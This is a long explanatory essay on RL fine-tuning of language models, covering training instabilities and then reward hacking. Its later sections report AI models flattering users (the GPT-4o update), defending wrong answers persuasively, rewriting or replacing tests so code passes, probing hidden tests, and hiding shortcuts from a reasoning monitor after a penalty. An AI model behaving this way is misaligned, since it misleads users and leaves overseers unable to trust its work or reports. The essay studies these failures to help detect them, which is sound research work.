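Large projects often generate text with one program, such as SGLang or vLLM, and update the model with another, such as Megatron. The two programs load the same parameters but give slightly different probabilities. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to rounding. A computer rounds as it adds, so the order of additions affects the total. Programs choose different orders depending on the hardware and the number of requests in progress.

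Let μ be the generating program's probability for a token and π the training program's. PPO and GRPO usually compare the new π with the old π, as if the old π had produced the text. The text actually came from μ, so the full weight should be

π_new / μ = (π_new / π_old) × (π_old / μ)

Ordinary code leaves out the second factor. Truncated importance sampling restores it but caps it, so that one odd token cannot dominate an update. Chang and colleagues used this correction when they trained Rufus-Air on reasoning and coding. Their two programs also differed in precision, since most layers used 8-bit numbers for generation and 16-bit numbers for training.

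*Tmax* used DPPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves a token out of the update if its two probabilities differ too much. In an early comparison, DPPO limited how far training collapsed. *Tmax* also ran the layer that produces the final token scores at 32-bit precision, which greatly reduced the largest gaps between the two probabilities for a Qwen 3.5 model. Qwen 3, an older model, had no such gaps even without the extra precision, so whether the same code is stable can depend on the model.

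#### Mixture-of-experts models

Rounding matters more in a mixture-of-experts model such as Rufus-Air. Each expert layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so the model uses only some of its parameters at a time. When two experts are almost tied for the last place, a rounding difference can decide which one the router picks. The token then passes through a different expert in training than it did in generation.

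Ma and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then ran the same text through Megatron. About 10 percent of the routers chose different experts, and 94 percent of tokens were sent to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs was about 0.0015 nats per token, compared with 0.0006 for an 8-billion-parameter model without experts.

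These small per-token numbers add up over a text. At 0.0015 nats per token, a 15-token film review accumulates about 0.02 nats. A 30,000-token response, the limit in Rufus-Air's reasoning stage, would accumulate 45 nats, even though both programs run the same model.

To reduce the mismatch, Ma and colleagues record the experts that the generating program chose and reuse them in training. The training program still calculates how much weight each expert gets, so the router can keep learning. This method, rollout routing replay, halved the divergence to 0.00075 nats per token and made large gaps in probability ten times rarer, while slowing training by 3.45 percent. In one of their mathematics runs without replay, GRPO collapsed at step 120. They report that replay prevented collapse in their mathematics and software engineering experiments. Chang and colleagues adopted it for reasoning and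 for all three agent stages. The mismatch comes from the architecture and the software, so it should also arise when a team trains a mixture-of-experts model on chat.

#### Conversations that change between generation and training

Multi-turn training can introduce another mismatch when a program saves each turn as text and later converts it back into tokens. If the policy wrote a word as two tokens and the conversion produces one, training rewards a token that the policy never generated. Chang and colleagues avoid this by storing the original tokens. This also prevents the chat format from altering earlier turns when the program reapplies it, and keeps the program from training on tool calls that other software has repaired.

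*RTPO* (2026) describes a similar problem with memory. An agent on a long task often works from a shortened or summarized history, but the training program may recompute its probabilities from the full history. The agent software in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026), for example, condenses the history when only 16,000 tokens of a 256,000-token window remain. The training program has to use the same context the policy had at each point, or it will compute the probabilities of the policy's actions from the wrong text.

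### Samples from an older policy

Students who use PPO train on slightly stale data, because the policy changes while the program makes several passes over the same batch. Lambert says two to four passes are typical and warns that after six the policy has moved too far from the version that generated the text.

In large agent runs, staleness comes from scheduling. Some attempts take far longer than others, and processors would sit idle if training waited for the slowest, so asynchronous training updates the policy while generation continues. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* allows a sample to be at most 5 versions behind the current policy, and *Tmax* uses a limit of 4. *Environment Evolution* also lets a response continue across an update, so different parts of one response can come from different versions of the policy.

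According to *RTPO*, long attempts are affected most, because training on shorter ones has already changed the policy by the time the long ones finish. If harder tasks take longer, the model learns about them from its oldest data. Chang and colleagues avoided this in the reasoning stage by alternating generation and training on the same processors. This kept the samples fresher, but each step had to wait for generation to finish.

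### Truncated answers and changing length

In the film-review exercise, the program fixes the length of each continuation, and the classifier scores it even if it stops mid-sentence. A reasoning model that reaches its length limit may not have given an answer. Scoring its response zero would penalize long reasoning that might have succeeded, so Chang and colleagues excluded truncated responses from the update. OpenAI's 2019 code instead penalized responses that lacked a full stop, giving them a score of −1.

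Excluding these responses also reduces the data the model learns from. In Rufus-Air's reasoning stage, the share of truncated responses rose from about 3 percent to 15 to 20 percent after about 40 rounds of sampling. In the coding stage, 11 to 28 percent of responses reached the limit of 64,000 tokens. At 28 percent, the model learned nothing from about 2,300 of the 8,192 responses in a round, and these probably came disproportionately from hard problems. The team doubled the limit after step 23, and truncation fell below 0.1 percent. The mean reward rose from 0.34 to 0.42 by step 34, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 74.5 to a peak of 75.9. No parallel run kept the old limit, so some of the improvement may have come from further training.

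Response length can also collapse. *RPO* (2026) shows a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model's responses shrinking suddenly around iteration 200 of GRPO. In the same experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 8.6 percent in accuracy. The paper proposes an alternative to GRPO, and its results come from one training setup, so other GRPO runs may not fail at the same point.

Shorter answers are sometimes an improvement, so a length curve has to be read alongside the scores and the text. When Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air to follow instructions, the average response fell from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600 while its test scores rose, because unnecessary text could break one of the user's requirements. In another version, they also rewarded optional qualities, with about ten criteria per prompt, and the model became long-winded.

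Preference data for chat RLHF can favor length. In all three datasets that Chang and colleagues considered for their final stage, the responses people chose were longer on average than the ones they rejected. The gap was largest in Arena Human Preference, where chosen responses averaged 1,055 tokens and rejected ones 624. People may have preferred the longer answers for their content, but a reward model trained on these choices could also learn to reward length.

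### Noisy graders

The film-review classifier gives the same text the same score every time. Rufus-Air's web-search stage used a language model to judge answers, and this judge could give partial credit and did not always give the same answer the same score. The usual form of GRPO can give small, unreliable differences in such scores as much weight as a correct answer.

Suppose k of G responses succeed and beat the others by a gap of Δ. A success is then Δ(G − k)/G above the group's average. The standard deviation is Δ√[k(G − k)/(G(G − 1))]. Dividing the first by the second gives

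advantage of a success = √[(G − k)(G − 1)/(kG)]

The gap Δ cancels out, so for a lone success among 16 responses the result is 3.75 whether the gap is 1.0 or 0.1. The table compares this with only subtracting the average, without the division.

| Group of 16 responses | Standard deviation | Advantage after subtracting the average | Advantage after also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
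| One success, gap of 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 3.75 |
| One success, gap of 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.094 | 3.75 |
| Eight successes, gap of 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

A gap of 1.0 could mean that one response found the right answer and the others did not, while a gap of 0.1 could be partial credit or just the judge's inconsistency. With the division, both gaps have the same effect on training, and each counts almost four times as much as a success in an evenly divided group. Lopsided groups like these were common in this stage because the team had selected questions that the model solved in one to three of eight trial attempts.

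Chang and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in whether they used the division. The model scored 55.8 to 64.8 on held-out questions without it and 49.7 to 58.7 with it. The run with the division also had a faster rise in entropy, without a matching gain in accuracy, and it trailed at every matched evaluation. Each setting was run only once, and the stage's validation set had only 200 questions, so a single score could easily be off by three or four points. Still, the consistent gap is good evidence against using the division in search training with a noisy judge.

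The arithmetic is the same for chat. If a program samples five responses per prompt and divides by the standard deviation, one response that scores higher than four equal ones gets an advantage of 1.79, whether it leads by 4 points on the reward model's scale or by 0.4. Rufus-Air's reward model had trouble with HelpSteer3 prompts, which suggests that noisy grading is a practical concern in chat RLHF too. But Chang and colleagues do not report a comparison like the one for web search, so how much the division harms chat training remains an open question.

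Larger groups and batches reduce the effect of any one bad score, and Lambert calls larger batches one of the cheapest ways to stabilize RLHF. In early *Tmax* experiments, groups of 32 limited collapse better than groups of 8 at the same total batch size.

A grader can also fail for reasons unrelated to the answer. In Rufus-Air's coding-agent stage, some attempts ended because a sandbox did not start or a connection dropped. If a group of four attempts has two successes, one real failure and one crash, counting the crash as a failure gives an average reward of 0.5 and penalizes the policy for a crash it did not cause. Chang and colleagues removed such attempts before computing the average, which would be 0.67 here.

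### How the number of turns changes the risk

The first version of *Tmax* links instability to the number of turns. Terminal tasks often took more than 20 steps, and many runs collapsed after 300 updates. Instability increased after about 10 assistant turns and did not appear in pilot experiments with fewer than 5. The paper gives no measurements for this comparison. Attempts with more turns are also usually longer, so the number of turns may not be the cause. Still, the pattern fits the mechanisms above, since each turn adds tokens on which two programs can differ and makes it harder to tell which action earned the reward.

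*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that search and write reports, likewise describes PPO and GRPO as stable in single-turn training but often unstable over several turns. One cause is "void turns", which do not advance the task, such as fragments or repeated text. The model reads its own earlier output on the next turn, so one bad turn makes another more likely. One remedy the survey covers is to drop from training any attempt that contains a void turn.

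A single reply to a chat prompt is on the safer side of the *Tmax* threshold. Rufus-Air's RLHF stage trained on individual responses, and its main reported difficulties were unreliable scores, growing length and damage to other skills. Long conversations may be closer to agent training. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains tutors of 4 to 27 billion parameters in conversations of up to 22 turns. It uses DPPO because standard GRPO tends to collapse at that length, and it has a judge vote three times on each of two criteria to reduce the effect of a stray score. This setup differs from ordinary chat RLHF because the reward depends partly on what a simulated student learns, but it suggests that the instabilities of agent training can affect conversations too.

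Public evidence on large-scale instability is strongest for reasoning and agent tasks. Problems with separate programs or expert routing probably carry over to chat, because they do not depend on the kind of reward. Staleness and collapse over many turns may matter much less when the model writes one short answer.

The film-review exercise reasonably omits routing errors and asynchronous generation. It was not designed to show faults in distributed systems, GPT-2 has no experts, and one graphics card is enough to teach the algorithm. Hugging Face's team describes its reproduction as educational and directs people who need larger models to the TRL library. The exercise also omits noisy grades and truncated answers, which can occur without a cluster, because its classifier is perfectly consistent and its texts have a fixed length. A student could therefore divide by the group's standard deviation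 throughout the course and have no reason to suspect that this might amplify a grader's mistakes.

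## What reward hacking looks like

Instability usually shows up in the training curves, but reward hacking may not, because the measured reward rises as it would in a successful run. Students therefore learn to detect reward hacking by reading the policy's outputs, which works well in the sentiment exercise. Reading outputs works less well for a chat model, because its reward model has usually been trained on comparisons between fluent answers, so the answers that exploit it tend to be fluent too.

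### Broken text with a near-perfect score

Ziegler and colleagues ran their mock sentiment task without a KL penalty and printed continuations of three book excerpts. The excerpts were about a woman thinking of a man she loves, two people arguing about clothes, and someone asking whether a passenger could have missed a flight that exploded. The policy continued all three with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" and similar text. Its mean score was about +8.0 in log odds, or a 99.97 percent probability of a positive review. A second policy, which also received a bonus for varied output, varied its wording a little more ("Love this ride instantly tightly") and scored about as high.

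The classifier had learned to separate favorable Amazon reviews from unfavorable ones. A very simple classifier might add 1 to the log odds for each favorable word, so eight such words would score 8 in any order. The real one was a small transformer that could take word order into account, but shoppers do not write reviews like this, so its training did little to teach it to mark broken text down.

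With no penalty, the best policy produces whatever text scores highest. If one string scores well after every prompt, the policy can produce it regardless of the prompt. A reader can then spot the problem in seconds, because the text is ungrammatical and barely changes between samples.

The KL penalty easily prevents this kind of failure, but it is far smaller for fluent exploits. Suppose the reference model gives each of the string's 24 tokens a probability of one in 10,000. A policy that always writes the string is then 221 nats from the reference model, and a coefficient of 0.1 would subtract 22 points from a text that scores 8. If a chat model already opens one answer in 20 by praising the question, opening every answer that way requires a divergence of only about 3 nats. At the same coefficient, the penalty is 0.3 points, which would barely discourage the compliments.

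Even a sentiment classifier can reward fluent text that doesn't fit its context. Ziegler and colleagues' policy, trained with a KL penalty, was given a tense scene in which a character rises to her feet as calmly as she can. It continued with "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it," which reads more like a happy customer's review than part of the scene.

The policy trained on human choices showed a pattern that is harder to notice. The paper prints nine of its continuations for the sentiment task, and seven of them mention a smile, compared with two of nine from the classifier-trained policy and none of nine from the original model. Labelers had asked for positive and happy text, so a smiling character is a reasonable answer, and the sample is small. Still, a reader would have to compare several continuations to see the pattern, because nothing seems odd about any one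 of them.

Reward models for chat learn mostly from pairs of grammatical answers, so grammar rarely decides which answer wins. The reward model has to learn whatever else separates winners from losers. Some of those features help make an answer good, while others only tend to accompany good answers. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting reward hacking, gives two familiar examples: a model can come to treat length as a sign of accuracy and agreement as a sign of helpfulness.

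### Length

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so people have good reason to prefer some of them. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues trained chat models on three kinds of preference data and found that longer answers accounted for much of the rise in reward. A reward based only on length reproduced most of ordinary RLHF's improvement over supervised training. The original answers may have been too short, or the judges who measured the improvement may have favored longer answers as much as the reward model did.

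Preference datasets differ in how strongly they could teach a model to favor longer answers. In Arena Human Preference, chosen answers were on average 69 percent longer than rejected ones, the largest gap among the three datasets that Chang and colleagues considered. The gap was 18 percent in HelpSteer3 and 8 percent in HH-RLHF.

Answers can also grow longer without any preference reward. In Rufus-Air's reasoning stage, where a program checks the answers, the same team compared each response with the shortest correct one to the same problem. Responses no longer than that received no penalty, and for longer ones the penalty rose linearly with length up to a cap. If the shortest correct solution took 8,000 tokens, a correct solution of 20,000 tokens would get a lower reward than one of 9,000. Because the baseline depends on the problem, the policy can still write at length when no short solution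 works.

When Chang and colleagues rewarded optional qualities, the policy padded its answers to cover as many criteria as possible, which is a plainer case of reward hacking. Their final reward credited only answers that met every stated requirement.

When criteria are optional, the reward encourages extra paragraphs, because each one might satisfy another criterion and none can lower the score. When every requirement must be met, an extra paragraph can lose the whole reward by breaking a word limit or using a forbidden word. If each paragraph had a 5 percent chance of such a mistake, adding ten unnecessary ones would leave only about a 60 percent chance of earning the reward. The optional criteria came from the instruction-following stage, not chat RLHF, but a chat reward that gives credit for each point covered would have the same weakness. A reader who saw only one of the resulting answers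 might well think it was thorough.

### Formatting

Headings, lists and bold type make some answers easier to use, but they also make weak answers look organized. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and several highly ranked reward models all favored answers with features such as lists, links, bold text and emojis. They also found that biased examples making up less than 1 percent of the preference data were enough to give a reward model a significant bias toward such features.

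Because people and GPT-4 shared the preference, an evaluation by either could count an exploit as an improvement. This matters for any chat model that developers test with an automated judge, including Rufus-Air. Even a judge that did not supply the training reward is not fully independent of it if both give higher scores to answers with bold headings.

Rewarding a required format directly can go wrong in a different way. In Rufus-Air's web-search stage, the model had to put its final answer inside a marked box so the judge could find it. Chang and colleagues at first gave a small reward for producing the box. The policy learned to earn it by boxing a guess without searching.

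GRPO makes this easy to learn. If none of the 16 attempts at a hard question finds the answer, a boxed guess still earns the bonus, while an attempt that searches until its budget runs out earns nothing. The guess scores above the group's average, so the update makes guessing more likely. A guess also takes a few tokens instead of dozens of searches.

The team removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls before an answer could earn a positive reward. It also cut the reward by up to half for malformed calls and subtracted 0.1 points if the model ran out of budget without answering. Before training, it had discarded the questions that the model could answer from memory, about a quarter of the set. The policy could still get around the rule by making two pointless searches and then giving a memorized answer. The team looked for this by reading the full record of searches,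 because a boxed final answer looks the same whether the model remembered it or found it.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Agreement with the user is another feature that often accompanies a good answer, because many users are right. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues had the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 compare answers that endorsed a user's misconception with answers that corrected it. The reward model preferred the endorsement to a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. It usually preferred a correction with a helpful explanation to the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the endorsement almost half the time.

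The best-documented case in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, which reached ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days later, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and that this made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

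#### What changed in the reward

A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. The company combines several weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, partly by adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

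This can happen even when no signal is broken. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. With 80 percent of the weight on the primary signal and 20 percent on the ratings, the candid answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With weights of 60 and 40 percent, it trails by 0.2. The flattering answer scores higher once the ratings carry more than a third of the weight, and training then pushes the policy toward flattery.

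User ratings are still useful. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to rate an answer when they read it, often before they can know whether the advice was any good. Someone told that a risky plan is brilliant may be pleased at the time but regret it a month later. After the episode, the company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

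#### Which tests looked good

OpenAI's usual offline evaluations, which cover chat quality and personality as well as abilities such as mathematics and coding, had generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test also seemed to like it.

That test was a weak check on the new reward. It measured ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up data that the policy had trained on. If flattery raised the reward by pleasing users, it would probably raise the test results for the same reason.

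Experienced staff also spend time talking to each new model before release, and some said this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had no sycophancy test that could have delayed the release. It chose good metrics over a vague complaint and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

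By Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout finished, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will treat personality and behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good.

This evidence shows clearly what the tests missed but is weaker on the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no runs with the new reward removed. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode does show that fluent reward hacking can go undetected by a large set of measurements. It is weaker evidence against reading samples, because the only warning before launch came from testers who talked to the model. They noticed that something had changed but did not identify what.

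### Errors that persuade people

A flattering answer can make a careful reader suspicious, but a wrong answer with a good argument is harder to catch, especially if the reader does not know the subject. Ziegler and colleagues saw this risk in 2019, warning that it was "perilous" to test a policy on the same pool of labelers who had trained it, because the test shows only that the policy satisfies those labelers, not that their judgments capture what matters.

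In 2024, Wen and colleagues measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct, and the researchers compared these judgments with the known solutions. RLHF made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passage questions and 18.3 for the programming problems.

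On the passages, the trained models learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and to build arguments that were consistent but false. On the programming problems, they learned to write code that passed the simple tests a hurried person would try but failed others. Their code also became harder to read, which made the mistakes harder to find.

The size of the effect is now less certain. The ICLR blog post discussed earlier questions the result because the reward model had to score answers about a story without access to the story. The figures are therefore better evidence of what happens when a judge cannot verify an answer than of how often released chat models mislead people.

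People often ask chat models about law, medicine and unfamiliar code because they do not know the answers themselves. A layperson reading the medical answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* would have been unlikely to notice that they had become less appropriate. Such a failure can also occur without a false statement, as it did in the summaries from 2019, which were accurate but copied.

### When the model stops mentioning its shortcuts

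Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers more text to inspect. When a model is about to special-case a test or guess a result, the plan often appears in that reasoning. Penalizing such statements can train the model to leave them out while still taking the shortcut.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning too. The run was small and not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related words in the reasoning, fell by 61 percent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. These figures come from Google's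 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

The first figure would have been misleading on its own, as a rough calculation shows. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the drop in suspicious words would then come from the model writing less about each shortcut. A monitor that counted those words would have recorded a large improvement even though the number of shortcuts had increased.

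In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes it more likely that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

The penalty targeted shortcuts and did not come from a model of people's preferences between chat answers, so the percentages don't measure how often RLHF produces hidden exploits. The mechanism could still apply to chat. If developers penalize the symptoms they recognize, such as effusive praise in the first sentence, the policy may stop the praise but still agree with everything the user believes.

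### Fluent failures in small runs and broken text in large ones

Model size alone does not determine whether reward hacking produces gibberish or charming text, as a bug in the 2019 experiments shows. Ziegler and colleagues changed their code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward in a sentiment run with human labelers. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed coherent.

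Their description fits a simple calculation. Reversing the whole penalized reward gives

−R = −r + β log(π/ρ)

which pays the policy both for low ratings and for drifting away from natural language. Reversing the penalty as well restores its usual effect:

−r − β log(π/ρ)

Training therefore pushed the policy toward the text that people would rate worst, while the penalty kept it fluent. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit writing as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent.

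This was a coding error rather than reward hacking, since the policy did exactly what the program rewarded. It still shows that a policy's fluency depends on what restrains it, not only on its size or the subject of its task. The same kind of model on the same kind of task wrote gibberish without a penalty but fluent, maximally bad text with one.

The problem was obvious in the samples the labelers were reading, but they had no way to stop the run, and the researchers were asleep until it finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving labelers something like the cord in a Toyota factory that lets any worker halt production.

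Large models can also produce broken text. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without supervised examples first. DeepSeek reported endless repetition, poor readability and mixed languages in its output. The reward was based on the correctness and format of the model's answers, so jumbled reasoning did little to lower it. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. Agents trained over many turns can also produce fragments and repeated text (see the section on instabilities).

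Neither example comes from a reward model trained on chat preferences. When people or a good reward model judge the whole answer, obvious nonsense should score poorly, so the remaining exploits are more likely to be fluent. But a reward model was trained on only some kinds of text, and a policy that drifts far enough may find nonsense that the reward model scores highly. It is therefore reasonable for students to look for gibberish in a large run, but not finding any is very weak evidence against reward hacking.

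### What reading samples can and cannot detect

A person can reliably catch a fault that is visible in a single text and requires no outside knowledge, such as repeated words, a missing ending, or a film review that contradicts its own opening. The reader only has to understand the subject, and film reviews meet that condition.

Rare faults are easy to miss, even if they are obvious in the answers that contain them. If 1 percent of answers contain a fault, a person who reads 50 random samples has about a 39 percent chance of seeing one. Reading 300 raises the chance to 95 percent. A model that praises bad plans will also look normal on arithmetic questions, so a tester would have to show it some bad plans.

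Other faults appear only when a tester compares replies. A flattering reply to one business proposal may be fair, but giving the same reply to a sound proposal and a hopeless one is not. To check whether a model agrees with whatever the user believes, a tester can ask the same question twice, with the user favoring a different answer each time, and see whether the model changes its answer to match. Growth in length or formatting is clearest when the tester compares answers from before and after training, and a program can count both.

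To detect persuasive errors, a reader needs a known answer, or the time and knowledge to work one out. A five-minute check may miss them because the policy may have learned to exploit judgments made that quickly. To check whether an agent did the work, the reader needs the record of its actions as well as its reply. The model's written reasoning can also help, unless training has taught the model to leave things out of it.

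Automated detection can extend such reading but does not replace it. Beigi and colleagues compare a model's answers before and after RLHF, infer a reward that would explain the change, and break that reward into features a person can inspect. They tested this on three kinds of hacking, including padded answers and needless refusals. Given one hacked and one normal answer, their method ranked the hacked one as more suspicious 86 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 58 to 79 percent for the reward score alone and 50 percent for guessing.

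The method must start from a small set of known hacked answers. It flags a feature if the feature's contribution to the reward on those answers is more than two standard deviations above normal. It could therefore have helped with GPT-4o only after someone had recognized the flattery and collected examples. Before the launch, the testers who had read the answers and thought something was slightly off came closest to doing so.

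## Whether a better small exercise would correct the lessons

The sentiment exercise could mislead students because GPT-2 is small, because a film-review classifier is too simple a reward, or because the policy trains on only one task. A course can do little about size if each student has one graphics card, but it can change the reward fairly easily and add tasks with somewhat more effort. Experiments on models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters help separate the causes, because they reproduce several problems that chat developers report.

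### Summarization with a learned reward

In 2024, Shengyi Huang led a follow-up to the reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code. The team reproduced OpenAI's later work on summarizing Reddit posts, which includes all three phases of RLHF. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and trained each size with four random seeds. They first trained the models to imitate human-written summaries, then trained reward models on 92,858 human comparisons, and finally used PPO to train the policies on a million summaries with a KL coefficient of 0.05.

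Larger policies wrote better summaries. GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time. The reward models also improved with size. On held-out comparisons, their choices matched people's 62.8, 66.9 and 68.9 percent of the time, so even the largest disagreed with people on almost a third of pairs. The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

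Two of the four runs with the smallest model over-optimized badly. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats, which meant penalties of about 2.5 and 4.25 points at a coefficient of 0.05. The reward model's scores rose enough to offset these penalties, and both runs earned a higher penalized reward, the quantity PPO maximizes, than the other two. Yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time.

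Text that exploits a learned reward can still be visibly broken. The failed policies ran their words together without spaces, so a student who read the summaries would have noticed. The successful runs had a subtler problem. PPO's summaries were longer than those from supervised training, and its win rate rose with length. PPO still did better when the team compared summaries of similar length relative to the human reference, so length explained only part of the gain.

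These results support the view that the reward causes much of the trouble. Model size complicates the comparison with the classroom exercise, because even the smallest Pythia model here has about eight times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2. But the policies that learned to copy whole sentences in 2019 had only 774 million parameters. A model of about that size, with a reward learned from people, can evidently produce several problems that the film-review exercise hides.

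### Small models that cheat on coding tests

Small models can also show when reward hacking takes over a run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems. They completed 325 runs with GRPO, covering 33 combinations of model, prompts and settings, and recorded more than 19 million responses.

A response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests, but the researchers had left a loophole. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a testing function without showing it, and the program also accepted one that the model wrote itself, so the model could write a test that any code would pass. In the remaining runs, the prompt showed a few examples, and the model could earn full reward by memorizing their answers.

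Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the responses exploit the loophole. The starting model's hacking rate was not enough to predict the onset. Some models that hacked more often at first took longer to reach the threshold, and the same starting model could reach it at very different times under different settings.

Generating more responses per prompt made the onset earlier. The researchers attribute this to larger samples being more likely to contain a rare exploit, which training can then reinforce. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains an exploit. With 16 prompts and 16 responses to each, a training step has about a 23 percent chance of including one. With 64 responses to each prompt, the chance is about 64 percent. More responses also make GRPO's estimates less noisy, so a setting that stabilizes training can also lead the policy to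 a flaw in the reward sooner.

Starting with easy problems also led to earlier hacking than many other orderings. The researchers suggest this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when few honest solutions are available as alternatives to the exploit. A lower learning rate probably delayed hacking. When the rate was less than half the usual one, the error in the predicted onset was exactly zero, most likely because neither the simulated nor the real runs typically reached the threshold before training ended.

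Choosing the order of the problems with a simulator delayed hacking the most. For each problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else. It learns from earlier runs how rewarding one response changes these probabilities across all problems. The team used it to pick four promising orderings and tested them in real training. Hacking began 96.6 percent later on average than with four ordinary orderings, and the rate of correct, honest solutions before hacking took over was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms.

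The simulator also gives some support to teaching with small models. After learning from ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset for eight combinations of settings on the 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3 percent. It also needed a sample of the larger model's responses from before training. Both models came from the same family and faced the same problems and loophole, so the result does not show that a small coding model can predict hacking in a large chat model.

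#### Why scarce honest rewards matter

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two other small models, Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), on LeetCode problems and let them rewrite the tests. In the first ten or so steps, both models often tried to cheat but failed, because they wrote real tests that their own code could not pass. They then tried to solve the problems honestly. After about step 25, they mostly cheated, replacing the tests with print statements that always succeeded. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds.

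Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, went back to cheating. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct responses could count toward each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 made both models return to cheating sooner. Because the model and the problems stayed the same, this is good evidence that a shortage of reward from honest solutions was a cause of the return to cheating.

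The formula for the best policy helps explain the effect. If an honest solution and a successful hack earn the same reward, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays as it was in the reference model. Suppose the reference model solves a problem honestly in 20 percent of attempts and cheats successfully in 2 percent. Once training has eliminated the failures, about 9 percent of responses are hacks. On a harder problem that it solves honestly in only 0.5 percent of attempts and still cheats on in 2 percent, the share of hacks is 80 percent. In practice cheating can spread further, because the same print statement works on every problem, while each problem needs its own honest solution.

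These studies used verifiable rewards with loopholes the researchers had planted, so they do not show when a chat model will start to flatter people or pad its answers. But a researcher can label almost every response in them as honest or not, which is much harder when the reward measures how helpful an answer seems. The sentiment exercise lacks the competition between honest work and cheating, because the student asked for a favorable review and that is what the reward measures.

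### Whether larger models hack more

The 2025 student project concluded from one run at each of four GPT-2 sizes that larger models exploit the reward more often. The summarization experiments suggest the opposite, since the over-optimized runs that Hugging Face describes came from the smallest model. But those experiments paired larger policies with larger reward models, so the larger policies may have been less prone to over-optimization because their reward models were better.

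Neither coding study settles the question. Deng and colleagues trained both sizes with the same settings and saw hacking at both, but they used the comparison to test whether their simulator carries over from one size to the other and drew no general conclusion about which size hacks sooner. In Wu and Tang's experiments, only the smaller model returned to cheating on easier problems, but it also came from a different developer and was weaker at programming.

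More capable models can find exploits that GPT-2 could never carry out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) describes one that the evaluator METR found. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its early submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. This fits the textbook claim that stronger models search for flaws more systematically, though such models also differ in how their developers trained them.

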